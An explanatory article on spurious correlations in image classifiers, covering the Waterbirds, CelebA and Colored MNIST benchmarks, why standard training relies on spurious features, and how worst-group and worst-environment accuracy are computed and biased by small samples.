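# Worst-group and worst-environment accuracy under spurious correlations, and the colour-confounded image benchmarks that test them

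## Spurious features, groups and environments

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the data and the right answer that holds in the examples a system learns from, but that nobody expects to hold everywhere people will use the system. The standard illustration is a thought experiment about cows and camels from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). People tend to photograph cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels, can get nearly all of these photographs right by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel". This rule fails on a cow standing on a sandy beach, though anyone who looks at the animal can easily identify it.

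*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, returned for three photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels. One of the two got "mammal", and the other got only words for the scenery. Three photographs can't show how often this failure happens, but they show that it happens outside thought experiments.

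### What makes a correlation spurious

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we would not count on it to hold in future data as it did in past data. Statisticians instead call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, and such a correlation can still be stable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon's phase, and someone who predicted tides from moonlight would do fairly well.

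Machine learning researchers rarely use the causal definition. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found it in 12 of them, or 4%. The most common idea, in 44%, was that a model should use correlations that generalise to unseen data. Another 36% appealed to relevance to the task, 28% to harm and 18% to what a human would use, with some papers counted in several categories. Bell and Wang also object that "generalise" is incomplete. No correlation survives every conceivable change in the data, so researchers have to choose which changes count, and they often don't state their choice. The grass behind a cow is spurious only because the task is to name the animal, and it would be useful evidence if the task were to guess where the photograph was taken.

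### Features and ordinary training

The *label* is the answer the classifier should give, here "cow" or "camel". A *core feature* is one the task is meant to be about, such as the animal's shape. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data, but there is no reason to expect it to do so elsewhere.

The usual way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, small when the classifier puts high confidence in the right label and large when it puts high confidence in a wrong one. Training then looks for the settings θ of the classifier that make the average penalty over all n training examples as small as possible:

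minimise over θ:  (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th picture and yᵢ its label. Nothing in the formula distinguishes core features from spurious ones. If the landscape gives the right answer for 95 pictures in 100, a classifier that relies on it has already removed most of the loss. What happens next matters for everything that follows, and Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe it this way. Once the spurious feature fits the typical examples confidently, those examples contribute little further pressure to change, so there is not much left to push the classifier towards the core feature. It then deals with the remaining exceptions by overfitting to them, which lowers the training loss but does not help with new exceptions.

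### Groups, and the Waterbirds dataset

Measuring this kind of failure requires separating the typical examples from the exceptions. Researchers usually do this by dividing the data into *groups*, each containing all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Cows on grass form one group, and cows on sand form another.

The running example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with the bird photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which come with a pixel-level outline of every bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background from Places, a database of scenes. Water backgrounds show the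 ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list their sizes among the 4,795 training images:

| Group | Training images | Share | Does the background point to the right label? |
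|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% | Yes |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% | Yes |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% | No |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | No |

The last two are the *minority groups*, which are rare in training because their spurious feature predicts the wrong label. A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, about 95%, and wrong on every image in both minority groups.

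Researchers often use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, alongside Waterbirds, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, treat that group as the minority and the other three as the majority, because blondness is much less common among the men in the photographs than among the women. In Waterbirds, three landbird species are mislabelled as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses this known error to explain why two training methods unexpectedly did better on their worst group after the researchers changed the mix of species in a minority group than they did on the original data.

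### Environments

To define groups, somebody must name the spurious feature in advance and know its value for each training picture. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to avoid this requirement, so they started from the *environment*, a dataset collected under one set of conditions, such as one place, period or type of equipment. Many researchers call this a "domain". In the cow example, 80% of the cows in the first environment might stand in pastures, and 90% in the second, because its photographs come from another country. The link between cow and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which suggests that the link is not a property of cows.

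They complain that researchers usually throw this hint away by shuffling their data before dividing it into training and test sets. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, originally came from different writers under different conditions, but the dataset's creators mixed the writers so that both sets would look alike. Shuffling makes the test easier and removes information about what changes between sources.

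A small numerical case from the same paper makes the point exact. A quantity X₁ varies at random with variance σ². The target Y equals X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ². A third quantity X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ helps to produce Y, while X₂ is only an after-effect of it. Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone is simply X₁, in both environments. The best linear prediction from the two together is

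Y ≈ X₁ / (σ² + 1) + σ² X₂ / (σ² + 1)

which puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Inside either environment the second rule is the more accurate one, and ERM on the pooled data will favour it. But its weights move when the environment changes. If some new environment fixes X₂ at a million, whatever Y may be, the rule from the first environment misses by about 900,000, while the prediction from X₁ is no worse than before.

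Environments and groups are easy to confuse, since both are ways of cutting up a dataset. Qiao and Low relate them with a formula. Write Q_g for the distribution of pictures within group g. Whenever environments differ only in how common each group is, the distribution in environment e is a mixture,

P_e = Σ_g π_g^e · Q_g

where π_g^e is the share of group g in environment e, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and 80% of each stand in their usual landscape. The four groups then make up 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the environment. At 90% they make up 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. The pictures within each group are of the same kind as before, and only the recipe differs. Qiao and Low rearranged Waterbirds in this way: each of two environments received half of each majority group, but one received a third of each minority group and the other two thirds. They consider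 environment information generally easier to get in practice than group information. That seems right, since the place where a camera stood is often on record, while the value of a spurious feature usually is not.

### Two kinds of change at test time

Test data can differ from training data in two ways. In a *subpopulation shift*, they contain the same groups in different proportions. In Waterbirds, for example, 5% of waterbirds have a land background in the training set, compared with 50% in the test set. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. A classifier that does well on every group will therefore do well whatever the proportions, up to sampling error.

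In a *domain shift* the environment itself is new, and there is no such guarantee. Beery and colleagues measured one with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by the motion or heat of a passing animal. From 20 locations in the American Southwest, they used pictures from 10 to train a classifier, then tested it on other days at those locations and at nine new ones. The region and its species were the same, and the overall mix of animals was similar. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. No reweighting of the training pictures would have produced the new backgrounds. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks from real applications, formally defines domain shift as the case where the training and test domains do not overlap, and subpopulation shift as the case where every test domain also occurs in training. Real data can combine the two. Li and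 colleagues class FMoW, a satellite-image benchmark, as both because it shifts across regions of the world and across time.

Colored MNIST has digits in two colours, and the colour that goes with one label in training mostly goes with the other at test time. This reversal is a subpopulation shift because both colours occur with both labels in training and at test time, and only the proportions change. Qiao and Low accordingly list the dataset as a synthetic subpopulation shift whose minority groups dominate the test set.

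Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, reach the same verdict under other names, and they put numbers on it. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) at test time. Some values of z occur in only one of the two datasets. These make up the *diversity shift*:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz

The values that occur in both make up the *correlation shift*, which measures how far their link to the label y has changed:

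D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test, with both colours and both labels equally common. Both colours appear in training and in the test, so D_div is 0. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.8, which gives a D_cor of 0.8. A background from a camera location that never occurred in training would count towards D_div instead. When Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for existing benchmarks, most had one of the two at or near 0. Colored MNIST was among the benchmarks dominated by correlation shift.

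The terminology can still mislead. The Colored MNIST test set is a new environment in the sense of Arjovsky and colleagues, because no classifier saw it in training, but all of its groups appear in the training set. Roder and Schweighofer tested a harsher version of Waterbirds by removing both minority groups from the training set, 240 of its 4,795 images, which cut the share of waterbirds on land from 1% to zero. This is a borderline case under the definition, because the training set still had every type of bird and every type of background, but never in the unusual pairings. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, so even those 240 images seem to have helped it considerably.

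### Why researchers build such data

It is hard to tell why a model fails on ordinary photographs. Blond men may be harder to classify because they are rare, because the lighting differs, or because more of their labels are wrong. An experimenter who makes the data knows which feature ought to be used and sets the strength of the correlation directly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, built a numerical dataset in which the groups differed only in the label and the spurious feature, and two noise levels set how easy each feature was to read. Very large models did badly on the minority groups. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, the harm from size disappeared, which identifies that feature as the cause more directly than a set of celebrity portraits could. Making the data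 also helps with measurement. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted the birds into the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could put as many waterbirds on land as on water in the test set, which they could not do for CelebA.

Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are compromises between the two extremes. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) attributes the popularity of such semi-synthetic data to its relatively realistic inputs and decent control. *Corner Cases* (2025) applies the same approach to objects cut from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and varies their size, position and background. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text, planting artificial cues whose strength differs between two training environments and whose correlation with the label is inverted in the test environment. However,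 the experimenter also decides how simple the spurious feature is and how completely its correlation with the label reverses, and neither choice has to resemble what occurs in naturally collected data.

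## How a high average conceals a failing group

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that a classifier labels correctly. Every example belongs to exactly one group, so the average is also a weighted sum of the group accuracies:

A = Σ_g π_g · A_g

Here A_g is the accuracy within group g, and π_g is the share of the examples that belong to it. With the shares from the Waterbirds training set, the sum becomes

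A = 0.730 · A(landbirds on land) + 0.220 · A(waterbirds on water) + 0.038 · A(landbirds on water) + 0.012 · A(waterbirds on land)

In the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that uses only the background gets every bird on its usual background right and every other bird wrong, yet its average accuracy is 95%. The smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, barely affects the average. A classifier that mislabelled all of them and nothing else would score 98.8%. In CelebA, misclassifying every blond man in the training set would lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

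Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the dataset, so a failure hidden by the average on one dataset can show up in the average on another. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds and 2,255 landbirds on each background, so a classifier that uses only the background scores exactly 50% on it.

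Real networks are less extreme than the background rule. With ERM, Liu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 90.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%. When they trained and tested a classifier on images with the background removed, its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%. So the background seems to account for about 21 of the 35 points by which the worst group falls short of 100%. The other 14 remain without the background, presumably because some of the birds are hard to tell apart.

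*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for ERM on the same dataset. These two numbers can't both come from a plain count over the test set. The smallest test groups each make up 11% of the images, so 72.6% accuracy on even one of them would limit the average to 97.0% at most. The average must therefore weight the groups differently, probably by their shares of the training set. Such differences in weighting make averages from different papers hard to compare, even on the same dataset.

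Li, Liu and colleagues also report a wider gap for CheXpert, a collection of over 200,000 chest X-rays labelled as ill or not ill. Average accuracy is 89.8%, but worst-group accuracy is 31.2%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy can fall this low when a spurious feature leads the classifier to the wrong label, or when the group's label is rare and the classifier seldom predicts it.

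### Why using the spurious feature lowers the loss

Like the accuracy, the training loss is an average over groups, weighted by each group's share of the data. ERM minimises Σ_g π_g · L_g, where L_g is the average loss in group g, so in Waterbirds 95% of the weight falls on groups where the background matches the bird type.

If the core feature doesn't fully determine the label, the spurious feature adds information, so the most accurate rule on the training distribution has to use it. This was true of X₂ in the numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, and also holds in Colored MNIST, whose labels contain deliberate errors that can't be predicted from the digit's shape.

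The spurious feature can help even when the core feature contains all the information about the label. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study inputs with two parts, such as a boat and its blue background, where the label depends only on the boat. To measure how much a trained model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and compute the covariance C between the model's output on the edited image and the label of the original. C is zero if the model ignores the background.

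For linear regression with enough data and no penalty on large weights, C is zero on average. People usually add a penalty to stop the model from fitting noise. But a penalty on squared weights is smaller when a prediction is spread over two correlated features than when all the weight is on one, so C becomes positive. When Bombari and Mondelli held the penalty fixed and strengthened the correlation, C went up and the error on new data from the same distribution went down. The background is useful as long as boats in the test data also tend to have blue backgrounds.

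### Features that are easy to learn

In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, except for the few mislabelled species, so missing information is a weak explanation for a worst-group accuracy of 65%. A second explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first and keep relying on them. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) attributes one version of it to Shah and colleagues (2020), among others. In this version, the core and spurious features both predict the training labels perfectly, but the spurious feature can separate the labels with a simpler boundary, closer to a straight line. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network, tends to settle on the simpler boundary. Shah and colleagues tested this with images that combine a handwritten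 digit and a small photograph, where the digit is much easier to read.

In CelebA, the label and the spurious feature can be swapped without changing the photographs. Li, Liu and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy for ERM of 47.2% when the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, and 90.6% when the roles are reversed. The four groups are the same in both cases, and blond men are just as rare. The correlation therefore lowers worst-group accuracy much more in one direction than in the other, as simplicity bias predicts if gender is the easier feature to learn. Part of the difference may have another cause, since "blond" has a vaguer boundary than CelebA's gender labels and some of the hair labels may be wrong.

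"Simple" needs a definition that does not depend on the outcome. Bombari and Mondelli propose one based on how a feature varies across the training pictures. Most of a background's variance tends to lie along a few directions, such as from blue to grey. They tested the idea on 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The more evenly they spread the backgrounds' variance across all directions, the smaller C became. This result is about regression models, but it gives researchers a measure of simplicity that they can calculate before training.

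### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues found that missing information and simplicity do not fully explain why models rely on spurious features. To exclude both causes, they set up tasks in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary is enough to use it, and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. Models trained in the ordinary way still relied on the spurious feature.

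The simplest such task shows why this is puzzling. Let the core and spurious features each be +1 or −1, where the core feature always equals the label and the spurious feature equals it with probability p. The data then lie at the four corners of a square. Under some conditions, gradient descent converges, if it runs forever, to the *max-margin classifier*, the straight boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Here that boundary depends only on the core feature, however rare the two minority points are.

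*Geometric skew* arises because real images do not sit on just four points. Nagarajan and colleagues split the MNIST digits into two classes, the first five digits and the other five, and fitted max-margin classifiers to samples of different sizes. Larger samples needed larger weights to separate the classes, probably because they contain more hard examples. Suppose that a spurious feature helps to classify most of the examples. One solution ignores it and separates all the examples by their core feature, which takes large weights. Another puts some weight on the spurious feature to separate the majority, and uses the core feature only as much as needed to separate the minority. Because the minority is small, this takes smaller weights overall. The max-margin classifier is by definition the one with the smallest weights that still separates the data with a fixed margin, so it uses the spurious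 feature.

They turned this argument into a bound. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority examples by their core feature, divided by the size needed to separate all examples that way. The weight w on a spurious feature with values +1 and −1 then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If the minority is as hard to separate as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the upper limit on w is 0. If r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature then shifts the classifier's score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. The digit experiment used increasingly strong correlations in the training data and completely reversed them in the test data. Test accuracy fell further with each increase.

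*Statistical skew* arises because training time is finite. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so each affects the weights about equally. On the four points, the first step changes the core and spurious weights in the ratio 1 to 2p − 1, which is 1 to 0.9 when p is 0.95. Later steps should remove the spurious weight, but they shrink as the examples become well classified and their losses fall. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the spurious to the core contribution falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. At that rate, halving the ratio requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

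To separate the two skews in neural networks, they made two versions of each image in a set, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. This control set has neither skew. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact copies add no hard examples and leave the geometry unchanged, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from the imbalance in numbers alone. They tested a fully connected network on two-class MNIST, where the spurious feature was an extra channel with all its pixels on or all off, and a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a coloured line added to each picture. Both networks were less robust to changes in the spurious feature after training on the duplicated set than on the control set.

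### How larger models memorise the exceptions

A modern network can fit every training example, including all the minority ones, so one might expect a larger network to treat the minority better. Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite in their 2020 study, under a condition that summaries of the result often leave out. They did not use plain ERM. They multiplied each example's loss by 1/π_g, so that all four groups had equal weight in training. (With plain ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.)

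For CelebA, they trained a ResNet whose width, the number of channels in each layer, ranged from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took features from a pretrained network, passed them through between 1 and 10,000 random projections and trained a simple linear classifier on the result. They used the same kind of classifier on their numerical dataset. In all three cases, the average accuracy improved with size and the worst-group accuracy got worse:

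| Dataset | Best small model, worst group | Models large enough to fit all training examples, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | falls below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Numerical data | 71.5% | levels off at about 45% |

The small models could not fit all the training data. The best one for CelebA still had a training error of 12.4% in its worst group. The large models had no training errors, yet they failed on new examples from the minority groups. They had fitted the minority examples using details that did not carry over to new ones, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorising.

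Their explanation is that training tends towards the solution that requires the least memorising, and the settings of the numerical dataset allow a rough check. It has 3,000 training examples, of which 10% are in the minority groups. The core feature consists of 100 numbers, each with a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 100. The best rule that uses only these numbers is wrong on about 16% of the examples, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise about 480. A model that relied on the spurious feature would have to memorise only the 300 minority examples, because that feature is so clear that a rule based on it fails only on them. If all the groups were the same size, this number would rise to 1,500, and relying on the core feature would require far less memorising. Consistent with this, the researchers found that with equal groups, large models were more accurate on the worst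 group than all the small ones.

Giving the minority groups extra weight does not prevent this, because a model that fits every example confidently has almost no loss left to multiply. Sagawa and colleagues showed that, for the linear classifiers they analysed, the large model ends at the same max-margin boundary with or without the weights. They also proved that a large enough model gets at most a third of its worst group right in a setting where a small one gets more than three quarters right. The proof assumes that the majority groups make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, which is far more extreme than Waterbirds. Their CelebA experiment is better evidence for the explanation because it changed the number of exceptions directly. They discarded images until all the groups were equally large, keeping 3.4% of the data, and a large model then reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group.

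In 2025, Bombari and Mondelli extended the analysis to plain ERM, showing that a very wide network with random, fixed first-layer weights makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty on large weights, even when no penalty is added. The strength of this hidden penalty depends on how far the network departs from a linear function. In one test, a network with a standard activation function had a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and clearly relied on the spurious feature, while one with a nearly linear activation function had a penalty of about 0.005 and hardly relied on it. Even in this simplified model, reliance on the spurious feature depends on more than the network's size.

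In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks of the same size until the networks fitted every training example. Those trained with larger learning rates, which move the weights further at each step, relied less on the spurious feature. This held on Colored MNIST, on the images combining digits and photographs, and on CelebA with a larger, pretrained network.

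In their explanation, the network follows the spurious feature early in training. A large learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on the exceptions, which it gets wrong. Suppose a batch has 95 typical examples and 5 exceptions. If the network gives every example a score of 1 in favour of the answer that the spurious feature suggests, the exceptions produce 18% of the total logistic loss. At a score of 5, they produce 98%. The exceptions then dominate the next steps and push the network away from the spurious feature. With a small learning rate this push is weaker, and the network can keep the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions. The researchers support this with a strong correlation between test accuracy and the largest share of the loss that came from exceptions during training, though they say that a complete explanation is still a long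 way off. If they are right, memorising is common when training large networks but can be avoided.

### Why a random held-out split cannot reveal the problem

To detect a classifier that has only memorised its training examples, researchers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and test the classifier on it. This test does not detect reliance on a spurious feature, because the held-out data has the same mix of groups as the training data, apart from chance differences, so each group has the same weight in the average accuracy.

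Suppose a developer had only the 4,795 Waterbirds training images and set aside a fifth of them. The 959 held-out images would include about 11 waterbirds on land and 37 landbirds on water. The background rule would again score about 95%. A classifier that was 93% accurate in every group would score 93%, so the developer would choose the background rule. A bigger held-out set would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the same weighted sum.

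Tuning on such a split can also make a model rely on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli proved, for normally distributed data and enough examples, that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same distribution lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. A developer who picks the penalty by held-out error will therefore pick one that causes this reliance.

The developer could calculate each group's accuracy separately if somebody had suspected that the background might matter and recorded it for every image. Even then, with only 11 images in the group, the estimate would have a standard error of 14 percentage points if the true accuracy were 65%. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, which builds on the two skews, notes that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in the images. A classifier can therefore do well on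 every labelled group and still fail on a group that nobody labelled.

Waterbirds avoids the difficulty because its validation set is balanced across backgrounds rather than split at random. It has 133 waterbirds on each background, 466 landbirds on water and 467 on land, so the background rule gets 600 of 1,199 images right. Building that set required knowing about the backgrounds. The same paper objects that even training methods that need no group labels often depend on a validation set of this kind to choose their settings, and that people working outside the benchmarks rarely have one.

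## How worst-group and worst-environment accuracy are computed

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of the group accuracies A_g. Worst-environment accuracy (WEA) is the lowest of the accuracies A_e, each measured on all the test examples from one environment e:

WGA = min_g A_g  WEA = min_e A_e

Neither formula weights groups or environments by their share of the data, so a rare group counts as much as a common one.

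The environment version comes from a more ambitious goal. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor f with the smallest possible worst-case risk,

R^OOD(f) = max over e in E_all of R^e(f)

where R^e(f) is the expected loss in environment e. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is 1 minus the accuracy, so the highest risk corresponds to the lowest accuracy. The set E_all contains every condition under which the data could arise, including hypothetical ones, such as a world in which somebody has switched off the Sun. In their numerical example with X₁ and X₂, predicting Y from X₁ alone is the only rule with a finite worst-case risk, because some environment can make X₂ as large as it likes.

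Nobody can test a classifier in every environment in E_all, and the choice of E_all affects which classifier is best. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) discusses two extremes. If every environment shows animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps, so the best classifier uses it. If one environment is completely dark, no classifier can do well there. In practice, researchers take the minimum accuracy over the few environments they have, which, apart from sampling error, is an upper limit on the accuracy in the worst conceivable environment.

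### How the two measures are related

If environments differ only in how common each group is, a fixed classifier's accuracy in environment e is the average of its group accuracies, weighted by the group shares π_g^e:

A_e = Σ_g π_g^e · A_g ≥ min_g A_g

Since this holds for every environment, WEA cannot be lower than WGA. The two are equal only if some environment consists entirely of examples from the worst group, or from several groups tied for worst. In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues define the worst case over all possible mixtures of the groups, then observe that the worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group. WGA is therefore the lowest accuracy possible in any environment made from these groups.

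In this example, images have two colours and two equally common labels. In three environments, the colour disagrees with the label for 10%, 20% and 90% of the images with each label. The table compares four classifiers. One gives the label that the colour suggests, and another always gives the opposite label. A third uses only the shape and is right 75% of the time in every group. The last uses both colour and shape, and is right for 95% of the images where the colour agrees with the label and 40% where it disagrees.

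| | Colour only | Opposite of colour | Shape only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour disagrees for 10% | 90% | 10% | 75% | 89.5% |
| Colour disagrees for 20% | 80% | 20% | 75% | 84% |
| Colour disagrees for 90% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 45.5% |
| **Worst environment** | 10% | 10% | 75% | 45.5% |
| **Worst group** | 0% | 0% | 75% | 40% |

The colour-only classifier gets every image wrong in the two groups where the colour disagrees, so its WGA is 0%. Its WEA is 10% because the colour is right for 10% of the images in the worst environment. WEA depends on how extreme the available environments are. If the colour disagreed for 50% of the images in the third environment instead of 90%, the classifier's WEA would rise to 50%, but its WGA would still be 0%.

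The minimum should include the training environments, because the classifier that contradicts the colour scores best of the four in the third environment but is useless in the first two. Koyama and Yamaguchi take the minimum over the training and test environments together. On Colored MNIST, they report a minimum of 17.2% for ERM and 59.2% for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. A classifier that used the digit's shape perfectly would score 75%.

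Worst-group accuracy (WGA) can be zero even when average accuracy is not. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) report an average accuracy of 20.1% and a WGA of 0.0% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on a version of Colored MNIST with five labels and five colours. The test colours are unrelated to the labels, so a classifier that used only colour would be right one time in five overall, and never when the colour was associated with another label in training.

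The inequality between WEA and WGA does not hold in a domain shift, where the pictures within each group change too.

### The sampling error of a minimum

A group's measured accuracy depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. If the true accuracy is p and the group has n independent test examples, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points for a group of 642 images, the size of the smallest groups in the Waterbirds test set, and 4.2 points for a group of 50.

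Sagawa and colleagues report such errors for two training methods meant to help the minority groups. Equal sampling draws examples from all groups equally often, and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, equal sampling had a WGA of 88.0% (standard error 1.3 points) and group DRO had 91.4% (1.1). On CelebA, the scores were 83.3% (2.8) and 88.9% (2.3). The difference is larger on CelebA, but the evidence for it is weaker. If the errors were independent, the difference would be 1.5 standard errors on CelebA and 2.0 on Waterbirds. The CelebA errors are large because the worst group has only about 180 test images, according to the formula. Both methods are tested on the same images, so comparing them image by image would usually be more precise.

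Taking the minimum also biases the result downward. Suppose a classifier is truly 90% accurate in each of four groups, and each group has 50 test images. Some groups will score below 90% by chance, so the expected minimum is about 85.5%. The bias grows with the number of groups. With 50 images per group, the expected minimum is 81% for 25 groups and about 76% for 400 groups.

Larger groups reduce the bias. With the group sizes of the Waterbirds test set, a classifier that was 90% accurate on every group would have an expected measured WGA of about 89%. The bias also shrinks when one group is far worse than the others, since chance then rarely changes which group comes last. ERM has one such group, so its WGA is almost unbiased, while a method that makes all groups equally accurate gets the full bias. Measured WGA therefore tends to understate how much that method improves on ERM.

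Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study the same effect in measures of difference between groups, including the gap between the best and the worst. They simulated 5,000 people, divided equally into 5 to 150 groups. On average, every measure they tested overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. This can make comparisons between attributes misleading. In a dataset with 15 age groups and 40 languages, for example, a model may seem to treat languages less equally than ages simply because there are more languages.

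### Confidence intervals

The Wilson interval is a common confidence interval for a single group's accuracy, and *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing subgroups, uses it. If a classifier gets 45 of 50 images right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 79% to 96%. If it gets all 50 right, the interval runs from 93% to 100%, whereas the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of zero width. The toolbox also lets users exclude groups below a minimum size. This makes the results more stable, but Lum and colleagues object that it can remove already marginalised people from the analysis.

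A confidence interval computed only for the group that scored lowest ignores the possibility that another group is the true worst. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which studies patient subpopulations, uses the bootstrap to account for this. The researchers drew 1,000 test sets with replacement from the original and found the worst subpopulation in each. The 95% interval for worst-case performance spans the middle 95% of these worst-subpopulation results.

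This procedure lets the identity of the worst group vary, but it does not remove the bias. The original test set contains sampling noise, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the variance of each group's accuracy. In one of their simulations, 100 groups all had a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. Ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for that variance missed zero in all 1,000 repetitions. After both sources of noise were subtracted, the intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time. This correction is for the variance between groups, not for a minimum, but both sources of noise affect a bootstrap minimum too. In the example with four groups of 50 images, the average bootstrap minimum would be about 84%, compared with 85.5% for the original minimum and a true value of 90%.

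The tester can split the test set in half, find the group with the lowest accuracy on one half, and report that group's accuracy on the other, so that the same noise doesn't affect both the choice of group and its score. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen group, but that group may not be the true worst, and using half as many images increases the standard error by about 40%.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) computes a lower and an upper limit for each group, 1.64 standard errors below and above its accuracy, and takes the lowest of each across groups. Suppose one group scores 85% on 642 images and another scores 84% on 50. The small group has the lowest accuracy, 84%, and the lowest lower limit, 75.5%, since its true accuracy could be much worse than its score. The large group has the lowest upper limit, 87.3%, so the evidence of a problem is better for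 that group. If these three minimums come from different groups, the lowest accuracy may mostly reflect a small sample.

### Repeated training runs

These intervals describe one trained model. Retraining the same network with a different random seed changes its starting weights or the order of the examples, and often changes its WGA. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studies speech models, found this variation to be larger than the sampling error of the test set. Its rule for comparing two systems, each trained once, is that the difference should exceed 2.77σ, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The factor is 1.96 times √2 because both systems vary. For one measure of the gap between accents, detecting a difference of 0.5 would take 94 seeds per system. The paper estimated σ from only six runs, so it treats these seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

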